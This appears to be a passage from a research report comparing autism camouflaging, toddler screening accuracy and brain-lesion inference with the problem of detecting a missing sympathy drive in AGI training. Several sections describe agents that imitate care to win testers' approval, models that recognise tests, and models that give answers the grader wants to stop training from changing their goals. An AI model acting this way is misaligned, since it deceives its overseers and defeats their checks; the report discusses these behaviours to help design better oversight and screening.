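The adolescents with few visible signs had higher verbal ability and better self-control, which could have helped them learn and apply social rules. They also reported more anxiety, but this difference was only borderline significant and their parents did not report it. Among adolescents who understood the animations well, those with few visible signs did not reliably differ from those with many on any of these measures.

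"Poorly" here meant scoring at or below the median for typically developing adolescents, so at least half of that group would also have qualified. However, the adolescents with few visible signs averaged well below that median, which was 4. Their parents also reported fewer social difficulties in everyday life, so their typical behaviour extended beyond the examiner's room.

### The rules people describe

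Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), in *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, asked 136 adults online to describe their strategies. Of these, 58 had an autism diagnosis, 19 had no diagnosis but considered themselves autistic, and 59 had social difficulties but neither had a diagnosis nor considered themselves autistic.

Many of their rules were simple, such as laughing after the cues that usually follow a joke, asking people about themselves, or reusing phrases from television. Livingston and colleagues call this shallow compensation. It transferred badly to new situations, and participants felt that other people could often see through it. In deep compensation, people built something closer to a model of other minds, combining a gesture, a facial expression and the context to infer what someone was feeling. One woman stored patterns of behaviour for each person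 she knew to refer to later. Such methods were hard at first but could become automatic.

Nearly all participants (94%) rated their strategies as at least somewhat successful. More than half of those with a diagnosis found them tiring. People who had tried such strategies and given up may be missing from the sample, because the researchers recruited through an advert.

### Counting attempts and measuring the gap

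The most common measure is the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire, or CAT-Q. Hull, Mandy and colleagues based it on autistic adults' own descriptions of camouflaging and published it in *Development and Validation of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q)* (2018). People rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some concern compensation, such as having a script for conversations, and others concern masking, such as adjusting one's face to look relaxed. The rest concern assimilation, Hull and colleagues' term for getting through uncomfortable situations by performing, forcing oneself to interact or avoiding people.

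| Average rating | Autistic people (200) | Non-autistic people (202) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compensation | 4.42 | 2.89 |
| Masking | 4.55 | 4.29 |
| Assimilation | 5.29 | 3.32 |

The other method compares how autistic a person seems to an examiner with some estimate of how autistic they are. Lai, Lombardo and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and exploring camouflaging in men and women with autism*, introduced it with 30 men and 30 women. In its simplest form:

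camouflaging = self-rated traits − observed signs

Lai and colleagues first subtracted the group's average from each score and divided the result by the highest possible score. Suppose a woman rates her traits at 42 out of 50 when the group averages 35, which gives 7/50 = 0.14. The examiner gives her 3 out of 20 when the group averages 9, which gives −6/20 = −0.30. Her camouflaging score is the difference, 0.14 − (−0.30) = 0.44. Lai and colleagues made a second version using the test of reading mental states from photographs of eyes, then combined the two. Women scored higher on average, and a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 76% of the time.

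The two methods can give different results for the same person. Someone who tries hard to appear non-autistic and fails will score high on the CAT-Q but show no gap. Someone who camouflages out of habit, without noticing, may show a large gap and a low CAT-Q score. Arnold and colleagues report that the two measures correlate only weakly, perhaps because the CAT-Q measures how hard people try to camouflage, while the gap measures how well they succeed.

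### Whether the measures capture camouflaging

Eric Fombonne, a psychiatrist and autism researcher at Oregon Health and Science University, doubts both methods. Interviewed by Hess (2020) for *Spotting the problems with ‘camouflaging’ in autism research*, he points out that a gap between two scores does not show that anyone was hiding anything, because one of the scores could be wrong. He also thinks that the CAT-Q measures social anxiety better than it measures anything about autism, and that everyone manages how they appear, giving the example that he is short and tends to choose shoes with higher heels. Fombonne (2020), in *JCPP Editorial*, adds that the word "camouflage" fits autism poorly because it suggests intended deception.

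Some of the CAT-Q's 25 statements, such as "I always think about the impression I make on other people", come close to the sentence that Fombonne gave Hess as an example of an anxiety question, though that sentence is not itself in the questionnaire. Hull's own data also support Fombonne. Among autistic participants, CAT-Q scores correlated more strongly with social anxiety (0.44) than with autistic traits (0.34), and masking was unrelated to autistic traits. Arnold and colleagues found seven more studies in which the link with social anxiety was stronger, and only one in which it was weaker.

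Lai, Hull and colleagues (2021) replied to Fombonne in *‘Camouflaging’ in autistic people*. They agreed that the measures needed more validation but argued that people's own experiences matter when diagnosing adolescents and adults. McKinnon, Bougoure and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the construct validity of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire*, then tested the objection about anxiety. They gave 308 autistic adults the CAT-Q and questionnaires on social anxiety, fear of being judged and autistic social traits, and analysed which answers went together. Most CAT-Q answers grouped separately from the others, but some assimilation items overlapped with social anxiety and autistic traits.

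This is a good answer to the claim that the CAT-Q is just an anxiety questionnaire, but the CAT-Q could still be measuring ordinary self-presentation, which McKinnon and colleagues did not measure separately. Khudiakova, Alexandrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What We Know and Do Not Know About Camouflaging, Impression Management*, accept that camouflaging is a kind of self-presentation, but think it differs for autistic people mainly because they are often compelled to do it to avoid harm and because it takes them more effort. Similarly, *It is More Anxiousness than Role-playing* points out that a diagnosis of social anxiety disorder requires fear out of proportion to the real risk, while autistic people do face discrimination.

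### Late diagnosis and mental health

The diagnosed adults in Livingston's 2019 study were 30 on average when they were diagnosed. Many said they had coped well enough at school that parents and teachers missed their autism, and that clinicians later did not recognise compensation. Hull and colleagues mention adults whose clinicians told them they could not be autistic because they made eye contact.

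These accounts show that camouflaging can delay a diagnosis, but not how often. Arnold and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people with higher CAT-Q scores are diagnosed later. They note that most studies recruited mainly women diagnosed as adults, while the average age at diagnosis worldwide is about five. Fombonne calls it circular to treat a late diagnosis as proof of successful camouflaging, since some people diagnosed late may not be autistic.

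Many participants in the 2019 study linked camouflaging to exhaustion, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, and some felt like frauds when people praised traits they had only performed. In Hull's autistic sample, CAT-Q scores correlated with depression (0.28) and general anxiety (0.35). Khudiakova and colleagues found no published study that had followed people over time, so anxiety may lead to camouflaging as well as result from it. The assimilation questions have the most consistent link with poor mental health, and they are also the ones that overlap with social anxiety. But several participants said camouflaging had helped them find work and friends.

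### What exposes compensation

Participants in the 2019 study described when their strategies failed. Applying learned rules was too slow for fast conversation, and the rules did not cover unexpected turns. The strategies took concentration, so stress, distraction, noise and bright light disrupted them. One woman said that on a bad day "all strategies go out the window". Parties were harder than a doctor's appointment, which has a clear structure and involves only one other person. For some people, compensation broke down after a major change, such as the death of a partner.

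The evidence for these effects comes from self-report, not from experiments that varied noise or fatigue. But it suggests that compensation is most likely to work in the standard assessment, which is a structured meeting with one trained person in a quiet room. Role play similarly favoured the participants at the Williams syndrome summer camp.

### Why ability makes the error harder to see

The 2018 results suggest that, among people with similar difficulty working out what others think, those with more verbal ability appear more typical. *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour* tentatively supports this with data from young children, whose autistic social features seemed to predict how well they managed daily life only if their general skills were far below age level. However, an earlier study of nine-year-olds found nearly the reverse.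 *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* concludes that adults whose childhood signs have faded may no longer have the underlying difficulty, or may have learned to work around it.

An AGI could work around a missing social drive in the same way. Suppose an agent has no sympathy (w_S = 0) but an ordinary desire for approval. Its testers approve when it comforts someone who is crying, so it learns to do that, along with hundreds of similar rules over time. Many autistic people are moved by others' feelings and compensate for difficulty in reading them, so this agent is not a model of autistic people. The human cases support only the idea that learned rules can reproduce behaviour that usually has another source.

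The better the agent learns, the less its behaviour reveals. Suppose testers observe three such agents in 200 familiar situations each:

| Share of familiar situations the rules cover | Chance that testers see at least one failure |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 18% |

None of these agents has any sympathy, but testers would probably think the last one cares the most. Its rules might cover many new situations, as deep compensation can. If they covered every situation, the missing drive would make no practical difference, but the agent learned them to gain approval, so it has little reason to extend them to cases where helping someone would please nobody.

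Software does not get tired, but a developer could imitate some of the other conditions that expose compensation in people. For example, the developer could give the agent less time to reason, or a demanding second task to do at the same time, and see whether its consideration for others declines more than its other skills. Neither result would prove whether the drive was present. Consideration could decline in an agent with ordinary sympathy, because it also needs to work out that someone is in trouble, and could hold up in an agent without the drive, since Khudiakova and colleagues note that camouflaging can become automatic.

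The gap method might work better on a designed agent than on people. Hull and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how autistic a person is independently of their behaviour and self-reports. An AGI's developer could record its sympathy term directly. If the agent comforted a friend while that term stayed near zero, something other than sympathy must have produced the behaviour.

### Following a rule and performing for an observer

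Someone who uses the rule for telling jokes from lies wants to know which one they have heard, even when nobody is watching. Someone who forces eye contact at a job interview does it for the interviewer, and so has a reason to stop when the interviewer leaves. Neither person necessarily means any harm.

An agent that reads people poorly but wants them to do well might sincerely follow a rule such as "ask before you help". Another agent might follow the same rule only because it believes someone is assessing it. The two would behave identically in an assessment, so to tell them apart, a developer would need to see what they do when they believe nobody is checking. This is difficult if the agents can recognise tests.

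Current AI models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI describes models that reason at length about how a task might be scored. By the end of one kind of reinforcement training, this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a test. A model could also recognise a safety test but misjudge what the test rewarded. Good behaviour in a test that a model has recognised is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and bad behaviour can be misleading too.

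The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes take their own training into account, adjusting their behaviour based on how it will affect later versions of the model. In some cases, they describe these as future versions of themselves. Such reasoning could preserve bad goals as easily as good ones.

A model in training might believe one answer is right but expect the grader to want another. It could then give the second answer to keep training from changing its goals. Someone who saw only the answer would notice nothing unusual, because any sign of the conflict would be in the model's written reasoning.

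People in Livingston's study often began to camouflage after others bullied them for being different, and some did it less once they found workplaces that accommodated them. This gives developers a reason to be careful about how they respond when a model's reasoning reveals a fault. If they penalise the model each time, they may likewise teach it to stop revealing the fault without removing it.

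## Early screening: what signs in young children predict

Camouflaging takes years to learn, so one response is to look for autism before a child can do it. Paediatricians in the United States are supposed to give every toddler a short screening test. An AGI developer might similarly hope to catch a faulty social drive early in training, before the agent can hide it. But screening for a rare condition produces many false alarms, and screening very early misses many cases.

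### Why most alarms can be false

The sensitivity of a test is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 toddlers have a condition, and a screen for it has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%.

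| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 490 | 570 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,310 | 9,430 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The screen finds 80 of the 200 cases and raises 490 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 80/570, or 14%. If half the toddlers had the condition, the same screen would find 2,000 cases and raise 250 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 89%. The meta-analysis *Screening and diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder* reports a similar difference for a real autism screen. A positive result meant a 97% chance of autism in a group where half the children were autistic, but a 42% chance where 2% were.

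When a condition is rare, specificity matters most for avoiding false alarms. In the example, perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only to 29%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 45%.

### The M-CHAT in ordinary clinics

The most common autism screen for toddlers is the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers, or M-CHAT. Parents answer yes-or-no questions about their child's behaviour, such as whether the child plays pretend games. If the answers suggest autism, a clinician should go over them with the parent in a follow-up interview. If the concern remains, the clinician should refer the child for a full assessment.

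Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network*, followed 25,999 children from their toddler visits at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia clinics until they were between four and eight years old. The clinics screened 91% of them with the M-CHAT, and 2.2% of the children turned out to be autistic. The M-CHAT had flagged only 38.8% of the autistic children, and only 14.6% of the flagged children were autistic. It also raised more false alarms among children of colour and children from poorer households.

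The American Academy of Family Physicians reports that the test's positive predictive value was only 7.7% for girls. Fewer girls than boys receive an autism diagnosis, which would lower this figure even if the test worked equally well for both.

*Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* reports that other large studies of routine care found similar results. These results look much worse than the pooled result of 50 studies in Wieckowski, Williams and colleagues (2023), *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers*.

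| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guthrie and colleagues, one screening | 38.8% | 94.9% |
| Guthrie and colleagues, repeated screening | 49.6% | 93.7% |
| Carbone and colleagues, American clinics | 33.1% | 97.8% |
| Schjølberg and colleagues, 54,463 children | 31.2% | 92.5% |
| Wieckowski and colleagues, 50 studies pooled | 83% | 94% |

### Why research results look better

Much of the gap comes from how researchers count missed cases. The psychologist Roald Øien explains in The Transmitter's *Meta-analysis oversells popular autism screen* that most studies fully assess only the children who screen positive and assume the rest are not autistic. In the worked example, a study that found only 20 of the 120 missed cases would report a sensitivity of 80/100, or 80%, instead of 40%. When Wieckowski's team looked only at studies that followed children for more than six months after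 a negative result, sensitivity fell below 60%.

An older screen, the CHAT, had already shown the same pattern. *Autism screening at 18 months of age* reports that the CHAT looked promising at first, but a follow-up six years later showed that it had identified only 38% of autistic children.

Long follow-up also has a drawback. If a child screens negative at 18 months and is diagnosed with autism at six, nobody can tell whether a specialist would have recognised it at 18 months. Some of the children the M-CHAT missed may have shown no clear signs at that age.

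Clinics also skip steps that researchers carry out. In *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers*, the questionnaire flagged 459 of 11,190 toddlers, and 33 of those flagged later received a diagnosis. The follow-up interview cut the 459 to 105 and kept all 33, which raised the positive predictive value from 7% to 31%. But *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway for children* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) reports that clinicians in Carbone's study routinely left the interview out. It also cites a study in which doctors referred only 31% of the children who screened positive to a specialist. Many children are never given the questionnaire. *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays* (Carr, 2026) describes screening as "spotty" 25 years after American paediatricians first recommended it.

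Some studies test groups in which autism is more common. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* followed Swedish children who had been very premature or seriously ill at birth. The M-CHAT was less specific in this group (91.2%) than in Philadelphia, but its positive predictive value (31.4%) was twice as high as in Philadelphia, mainly because roughly 6% of the Swedish children were autistic.

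### Watching where toddlers look

Eye tracking could screen children without relying on parents' answers. In 2023, Warren Jones, Ami Klin and colleagues published a trial with 475 children aged 16 to 30 months at six American specialist clinics. The children watched videos of other children playing while a device recorded where they looked. Measured against expert diagnosis, the device had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 81%.

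Nearly half of these children were autistic, so about three in four positive results were correct. If the device worked equally well on all toddlers, 2% of whom are autistic, only about 7% of positive results would be correct. That is half the M-CHAT's figure in Philadelphia, even though the device detects a far larger share of autistic children. It may still be useful in a specialist clinic, where doctors have already selected the children they are concerned about.

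### What official bodies recommend

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Autism spectrum disorder resources for pediatricians*, updated in January 2026, recommends screening every child for autism at 18 and 24 months. The UK National Screening Committee's *Autism* recommends against screening the whole population, explaining that no test is good enough and that nobody knows whether screening improves children's lives in the long term.

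The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, neither recommended nor opposed screening young children for autism when no parent or doctor has raised a concern. Its *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016) found too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. An update is in progress, but AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that cancelled meetings and staff losses kept the panel from taking up any recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026.

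These bodies disagree mainly about how much proof screening needs. In Philadelphia, autistic children whom the M-CHAT flagged were diagnosed about seven months earlier than those it missed. However, their autism may have been easier to recognise, which would have led to an earlier diagnosis even without screening.

The benefit of finding autism earlier is also uncertain. According to the USPSTF, three of the four trials of intensive early therapy that measured thinking and language skills found gains of 11 to 16 points on tests of thinking, but these trials recruited children who already had a diagnosis. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2024) found only four studies of therapy for children identified by screening, and most showed no significant improvement on the outcomes that mattered. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises doctors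 to start help for any developmental delay without waiting for an autism diagnosis. This makes a missed diagnosis less harmful, because a child who struggles to speak can still get speech therapy.

### Faces, red balls and callous-unemotional traits

No comparable national programme screens children for callous-unemotional traits, but researchers have looked for early signs. Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, tested 213 babies at about five weeks old. An examiner held each baby and recorded how well the baby's eyes and head followed first the examiner's face and then a red ball. When the children were two and a half, parents answered questions such as whether the child showed guilt, was affectionate and tried to help someone who was hurt.

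Babies who followed a face less, relative to a ball, had more callous-unemotional traits as toddlers. This fits the evidence that some older children with these traits fail to recognize fear in others because they look less at people's eyes. But the effect was small. Babies one standard deviation less interested in faces scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the traits. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 19% of babies in the bottom tenth for interest in faces would be in the top tenth for these traits as toddlers, compared with 10% by chance.

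The link was not reliable among boys alone, but neither was the difference between boys and girls. The outcome was measured only by parents' ratings, at an age when many children refuse to share.

Predictions over longer periods are not much better. In 2007, Donald Lynam and colleagues compared mothers' ratings of psychopathic traits in 13-year-old boys with assessments of the same people at 24, and found a correlation of 0.31. The traits therefore persist to some degree, but only about 22% of the boys in the highest tenth at 13 would be in the highest tenth at 24, on the same assumption about bell curves.

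Antisocial behaviour shows a similar asymmetry. The sociologist Lee Robins, who followed child psychiatric patients for decades, concluded in 1978 that nearly all seriously antisocial adults had been antisocial as children, but that most antisocial children did not become antisocial adults. A researcher who studied the childhoods of adult offenders would find warning signs in almost every one, and might greatly overestimate what those signs predict.

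### What a label can do

A false alarm for autism can cause worry, especially when a family has to wait months for a full assessment. The diagnosis itself can also change. Grigore and colleagues found that, depending on the study, 72 to 100% of young children kept their autism diagnosis at a later assessment. One of the studies reporting 100% let clinicians postpone difficult decisions, and 71% of the children whose diagnosis was postponed turned out not to be autistic.

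A label that suggests a child is dangerous can do more harm. In a 2003 experiment by John Edens and colleagues, students read about a 16-year-old convicted of murder. They were more likely to support a death sentence if the description gave him psychopathic traits. A teacher who expected a seven-year-old to develop such traits might be quicker to punish the child and less forgiving, even though the prediction would probably be wrong.

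Measuring callous-unemotional traits can still help adults choose what support to offer. In 2012, Mark Dadds and colleagues reported a trial with 195 children who had conduct problems or other difficulties. Adding emotion-recognition training to the usual treatment made no difference overall, but it reduced conduct problems in children who scored high on these traits. If this result holds up, a high score is more useful for choosing a treatment than for predicting how a child will develop.

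### Screening an AGI in training

If a developer screens young AGIs for weak sympathy with a test as accurate as the one in the worked example, the meaning of a result depends on how often training produces the fault.

| Share of training runs with the fault | Chance that a flagged agent has it | Chance that a passing agent has it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 14% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 39% |

If the fault is rare, six in seven alarms are false, and a team in a hurry might learn to ignore them. If it is common, passing the test means little, because a developer who kept restarting training until an agent passed would still have a 39% chance of ending up with a faulty one. Nobody knows how common the fault would be, but Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default, which is a reason to worry that it would be common.

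False alarms also do less harm with an AGI, because they waste computing time but do not frighten a family or stigmatise a child. A missed fault could be catastrophic, so the developer should set a more sensitive threshold than a paediatrician would and accept more false alarms.

Some faults will not be visible early on because they depend on abilities the agent hasn't developed yet. For example, an agent cannot flatter people effectively until it can predict what pleases them. Similarly, Jones and Klin reported in 2013 that babies later diagnosed with autism looked at eyes about as much as other babies at two months, but that their attention to eyes declined between two and six months, so a single test at two months would have missed the difference.

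Repeated screening can find cases that early checks miss. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe an Australian programme in which nurses watched for signs of autism at routine visits. Checks between 12 and 24 months found 61.5% of cases, and adding a check at 42 months raised this to 96.1%. But an AGI, unlike a toddler, might learn to fake good results. Early tests are harder to fake but reveal less about its later behaviour, so a developer needs both early and late tests.

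### Checking the test itself

Unlike a child psychologist, a developer can test many copies of the same agent, so that even a rare lapse is likely to show up. This only helps if the test situation can bring out the fault. If the agent behaves badly only when it has real power, testing more copies without power will not reveal the problem.

Developers can also restart training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent at an earlier stage. Bedford could not tell whether a weak interest in faces causes callous-unemotional traits or merely accompanies them. A developer could train two versions of an agent from one checkpoint, differing only in how strongly faces attract their attention, and compare how much they later care about people. Saved checkpoints also show when a change began. Højmark, for example, found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader.

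The developer's biggest disadvantage is that no population of adult AGIs exists. Guthrie could calculate the M-CHAT's sensitivity because several hundred of the children turned out to be autistic. A developer would need many fully trained AGIs with known faults to do the same for an AGI test, and creating them would be dangerous.

A safer option is to plant faults in much weaker agents, for example by setting w_S to 0.05 in some of them, and see whether the early test identifies the faulty ones. But planted faults may be unusually easy to find, just as the M-CHAT tends to detect the children with the most prominent traits, according to Øien. A test that works on weak agents may also fail on an AGI that reasons differently.

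The developer would also need sound agents, to measure how often the test wrongly flags them as faulty. Autism researchers rely on a specialist's assessment to determine whether a child is autistic. For an AGI, the only evidence of soundness might be that it has behaved well so far, which a faulty agent could also have done.

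## How far clinical cases can reveal the parts of a social drive

The templates in this report are based on two assumptions. The first is that when a condition changes one social ability and spares another, the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The second is that a designer can turn those parts into separate terms of a reward function. Neuropsychologists have argued about the first assumption for decades, and the second has its own problems.

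### Two injuries with opposite effects

Suppose a brain injury leaves a man able to recognise happy faces but not frightened ones. He may have lost a part of the brain that recognises fear. But fear may be harder to recognise than happiness, in which case many kinds of damage would affect it first. A second patient who recognises fear but not happiness would count against the explanation from difficulty, because difficulty alone cannot produce both patterns.

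This pair of cases is a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage harms Y but spares X, and another harms X but spares Y. The classic inference is that X and Y depend on different parts of the brain.

Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2009) reported a double dissociation in empathy. People with ventromedial prefrontal damage had lower cognitive empathy but ordinary affective empathy, while people with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus showed the reverse. This supports separating the estimate of another person's feelings from the reward that follows in the toy formula. Psychopathy and autism are often contrasted in the same way, but the evidence is mixed for both conditions.

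### Opposite effects without separate parts

In 1995, the cognitive scientist David Plaut showed that a double dissociation can arise in a system with no separate parts for the two abilities. He analysed a simulated neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Some of its connections led from a word's spelling to its meaning, and others cleaned up a rough first version of that meaning. Damage to the connections from spelling impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more.

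No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words. Concrete words got more help from the clean-up because they had richer meanings in the simulation. Plaut also found that lesions of equal size could, by chance, have quite different effects. A researcher who studied only the most striking patients could therefore mistake a chance effect for a rule about the brain.

Byrnes's theory contains a similar possibility, because it traces sympathy and approval to one circuit. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes Phoebe, a hypothetical woman who reacts mainly to eye contact and craves admiration, and suggests that many autistic people are nearly her opposite. They react strongly to someone at the edge of their vision but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, so their circuit is active mostly when nobody is thinking about them. Phoebe and such a person would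 form a double dissociation between approval and sympathy, but a designer who concluded from this that the brain has a separate part for each would be wrong.

Byrnes's account of autism is speculative. Many autistic people camouflage to avoid rejection, so they clearly care how others treat them, but fearing bullying is different from wanting admiration.

### Removing transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the chip from an early Atari games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start.

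Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each of these helps with simple operations, such as addition, that many programs use, but someone applying the usual reasoning about lesions would conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". A list of the transistors that Donkey Kong needs would probably help little in predicting how removing transistors would affect a fourth game.

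The chip should be easier to study than a brain, since it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and does not reorganise itself after damage. However, a brain injury affects millions of cells, so removing a whole circuit board would be a closer comparison. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a hypothetical neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. She picks out the few with faulty video and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still would not know how to build one.

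Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Social experiments rarely isolate one operation. Someone playing a trust game has to remember the partner's past behaviour, predict the next move, and weigh money against reputation, so damage to any of these abilities could change how much they invest.

### Williams syndrome as a different path of growth

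The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected to treating people with developmental conditions as if they had a normal brain with one part missing. A genetic difference affects development from the start, and each stage builds on the one before, so an ability that looks normal in an adult may have developed in an unusual way.

In 1999, Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome and people with Down syndrome. Among adults, those with Williams syndrome had larger vocabularies but were worse with numbers. Among toddlers, the two groups understood about the same number of words, and those with Williams syndrome were better at noticing a change in the number of objects. A researcher who tested only the adults might have concluded that, from birth, Williams syndrome spares a part of the mind for language and damages a part for numbers.

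The friendliness in Williams syndrome may alter later learning. Emma Laing and colleagues, including Karmiloff-Smith, reported in 2002 that toddlers with the syndrome were good at face-to-face interaction but had trouble sharing attention to an object, for example by pointing. A child who finds faces more interesting than whatever an adult is pointing at may miss many ordinary chances to learn about words and objects.

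This is a serious problem for the toy formula's version of Williams syndrome, which raises company or lowers wariness and changes nothing else. In a growing child, either change would affect whom the child meets and what the child learns from them. A designer who wanted to imitate the condition would have to make the change at the start of training, because changing the same number in a finished agent could produce something quite different.

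### Twins with the same damage

Even in adulthood, the brain can adapt to an injury. Becker, Mihov and colleagues (2012), in *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*, studied 36-year-old identical twins with Urbach-Wiethe disease. The disease had destroyed the basolateral amygdala in both sisters, and the damaged areas were almost the same size (1.12 and 1.15 cubic centimetres).

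| | One twin | Her sister | Healthy women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors in recognising fearful faces | Normal range | 91.7% | 16.1% on average |
| Stronger startle during unpleasant pictures | Yes | No | Yes |
| People in social network | 17 | 9 | 9 to 37 |

An earlier study had found a similar difference in affective empathy. The twin who recognised fear also responded normally to pictures of people in distress, while her sister responded much less. Researchers who had studied only one sister could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether these abilities need an intact amygdala.

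During brain scans, fearful faces produced unusually strong activity in two regions of the less affected twin's cortex. These regions also respond when people watch others' actions. Becker and colleagues suggest that they had taken over some of the amygdala's functions. She may have needed these regions to build her larger social network, or the network may have given her the practice that developed them.

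The researchers could not rule out that the disease began at different ages in the two sisters, or that one of them made better use of some surviving tissue. Looking at people's eyes restored SM's recognition of fear, and that sister might have learned to do this, but it would not explain her normal startle response to pictures of frightening scenes. The startle result is the weakest of the three differences, because the other sister scored 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, and about 7% of healthy people would score that low.

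### Panic without an amygdala

University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes an experiment by Justin Feinstein and colleagues which showed that people can feel fear without an amygdala. SM's case had suggested that they cannot, because she had shown no fear of snakes, spiders, horror films or haunted houses, or when someone held her at knifepoint.

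Researchers asked SM and two other women with amygdala damage to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which can briefly cause panic. All three gasped, became distressed and tried to tear off their masks. They said afterwards that the feeling was completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy participants panicked. The researchers had expected amygdala damage to reduce panic, because earlier work had shown that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

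The women with amygdala damage were calm before the test, while many healthy participants sweated and had faster heartbeats. The amygdala therefore seems important for fear of external threats, but not for panic that starts with a signal from inside the body. Years of tests had not revealed this because they all used external threats.

A single patient's panic is enough to show that people can panic without an intact amygdala. Feinstein's team also suggested that a healthy amygdala restrains panic, but that conclusion is much less secure. If the damage made no difference, there would still be about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked included all three patients. Other differences between the groups could also have affected the result.

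### How defenders of lesion studies reply

Defenders of lesion studies reply that a conclusion should not rest on one patient or one method. For example, *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* found differences in the right amygdala of people with panic disorder, and earlier scans had found smaller amygdalas in such people. These results fit the idea that the amygdala restrains panic, and they do not depend on Feinstein's three patients. But repeated panic might change the amygdala, so scans of people who already have the disorder cannot show which came first.

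Larger samples reduce the risk that chance or one person's unusual recovery explains a result. The study of 344 people that linked poor gambling performance to ventromedial damage is much less vulnerable to Plaut's criticism than the original study of six. But researchers cannot always find more patients. Even in Namaqualand, most experiments have tested only three to six people with Urbach-Wiethe disease.

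Researchers use another technique, lesion network mapping, to find what injuries in different parts of the brain have in common. They mark where each patient's injury lies and use scans of healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with that spot. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) applied it to 17 people who began committing crimes after a brain injury. Their injuries were in different places but were all connected to the same network, which is active when people make moral judgments and infer others' mental states. The technique helps avoid the mistake of assigning a function to a single spot, but it does not solve the problem of the twins, because a map of healthy brains cannot show how one patient's brain has reorganised. In addition, most people with injuries in this network never commit a crime.

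Animal experiments offer the most control. In older experiments, surgeons removed monkeys' amygdalas by cutting or suction, which could also damage nerve fibres passing through the area. Some of these monkeys became social outcasts. In 2001, Nathan Emery and colleagues instead used a toxin that kills cells in the amygdala but spares the fibres. Their monkeys approached other monkeys more than usual and were more sociable.

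A similar improvement weakened an explanation for the choices of people with ventromedial damage. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with that region, had seemed unable to give up an early preference. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues (2013) found that they could do so normally when the damage spared the nerve fibres passing through the area. Tumours and accidents do not spare these fibres, so some of the difficulties attributed to a damaged region in humans may come from damage to connections that pass through it.

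These replies work well as a defence of careful conclusions about which brain regions an ability needs. They help less with developmental conditions, because those don't involve damage to a previously typical brain.

### From a patient to a specification

Byrnes thinks researchers can work out the inborn social drives, but he doesn't rely on patients alone. He wants an account precise enough to resemble computer code. It must fit people's behaviour, make evolutionary sense, and correspond to circuits that neurons could plausibly form. In the conclusion to *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he calls these circuits "relatively simple input-output functions". He complains that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none on what it finds rewarding.

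He also proposes looking for the "thinking of a conspecific" flag by direct experiment. Researchers could locate the brainstem cells that detect faces, trace their connections to other cells, and test those cells one by one until they found the flag. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years, could speed this up.

Brain injuries are of limited use for this project. Byrnes places the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex in the part of the brain that learns, not in the reward function. If he is right, SM and EVR may have had ordinary inborn drives that received poor information or had too little influence on their choices. Genetic conditions could change the drives themselves, but Karmiloff-Smith's objection is strongest for those conditions.

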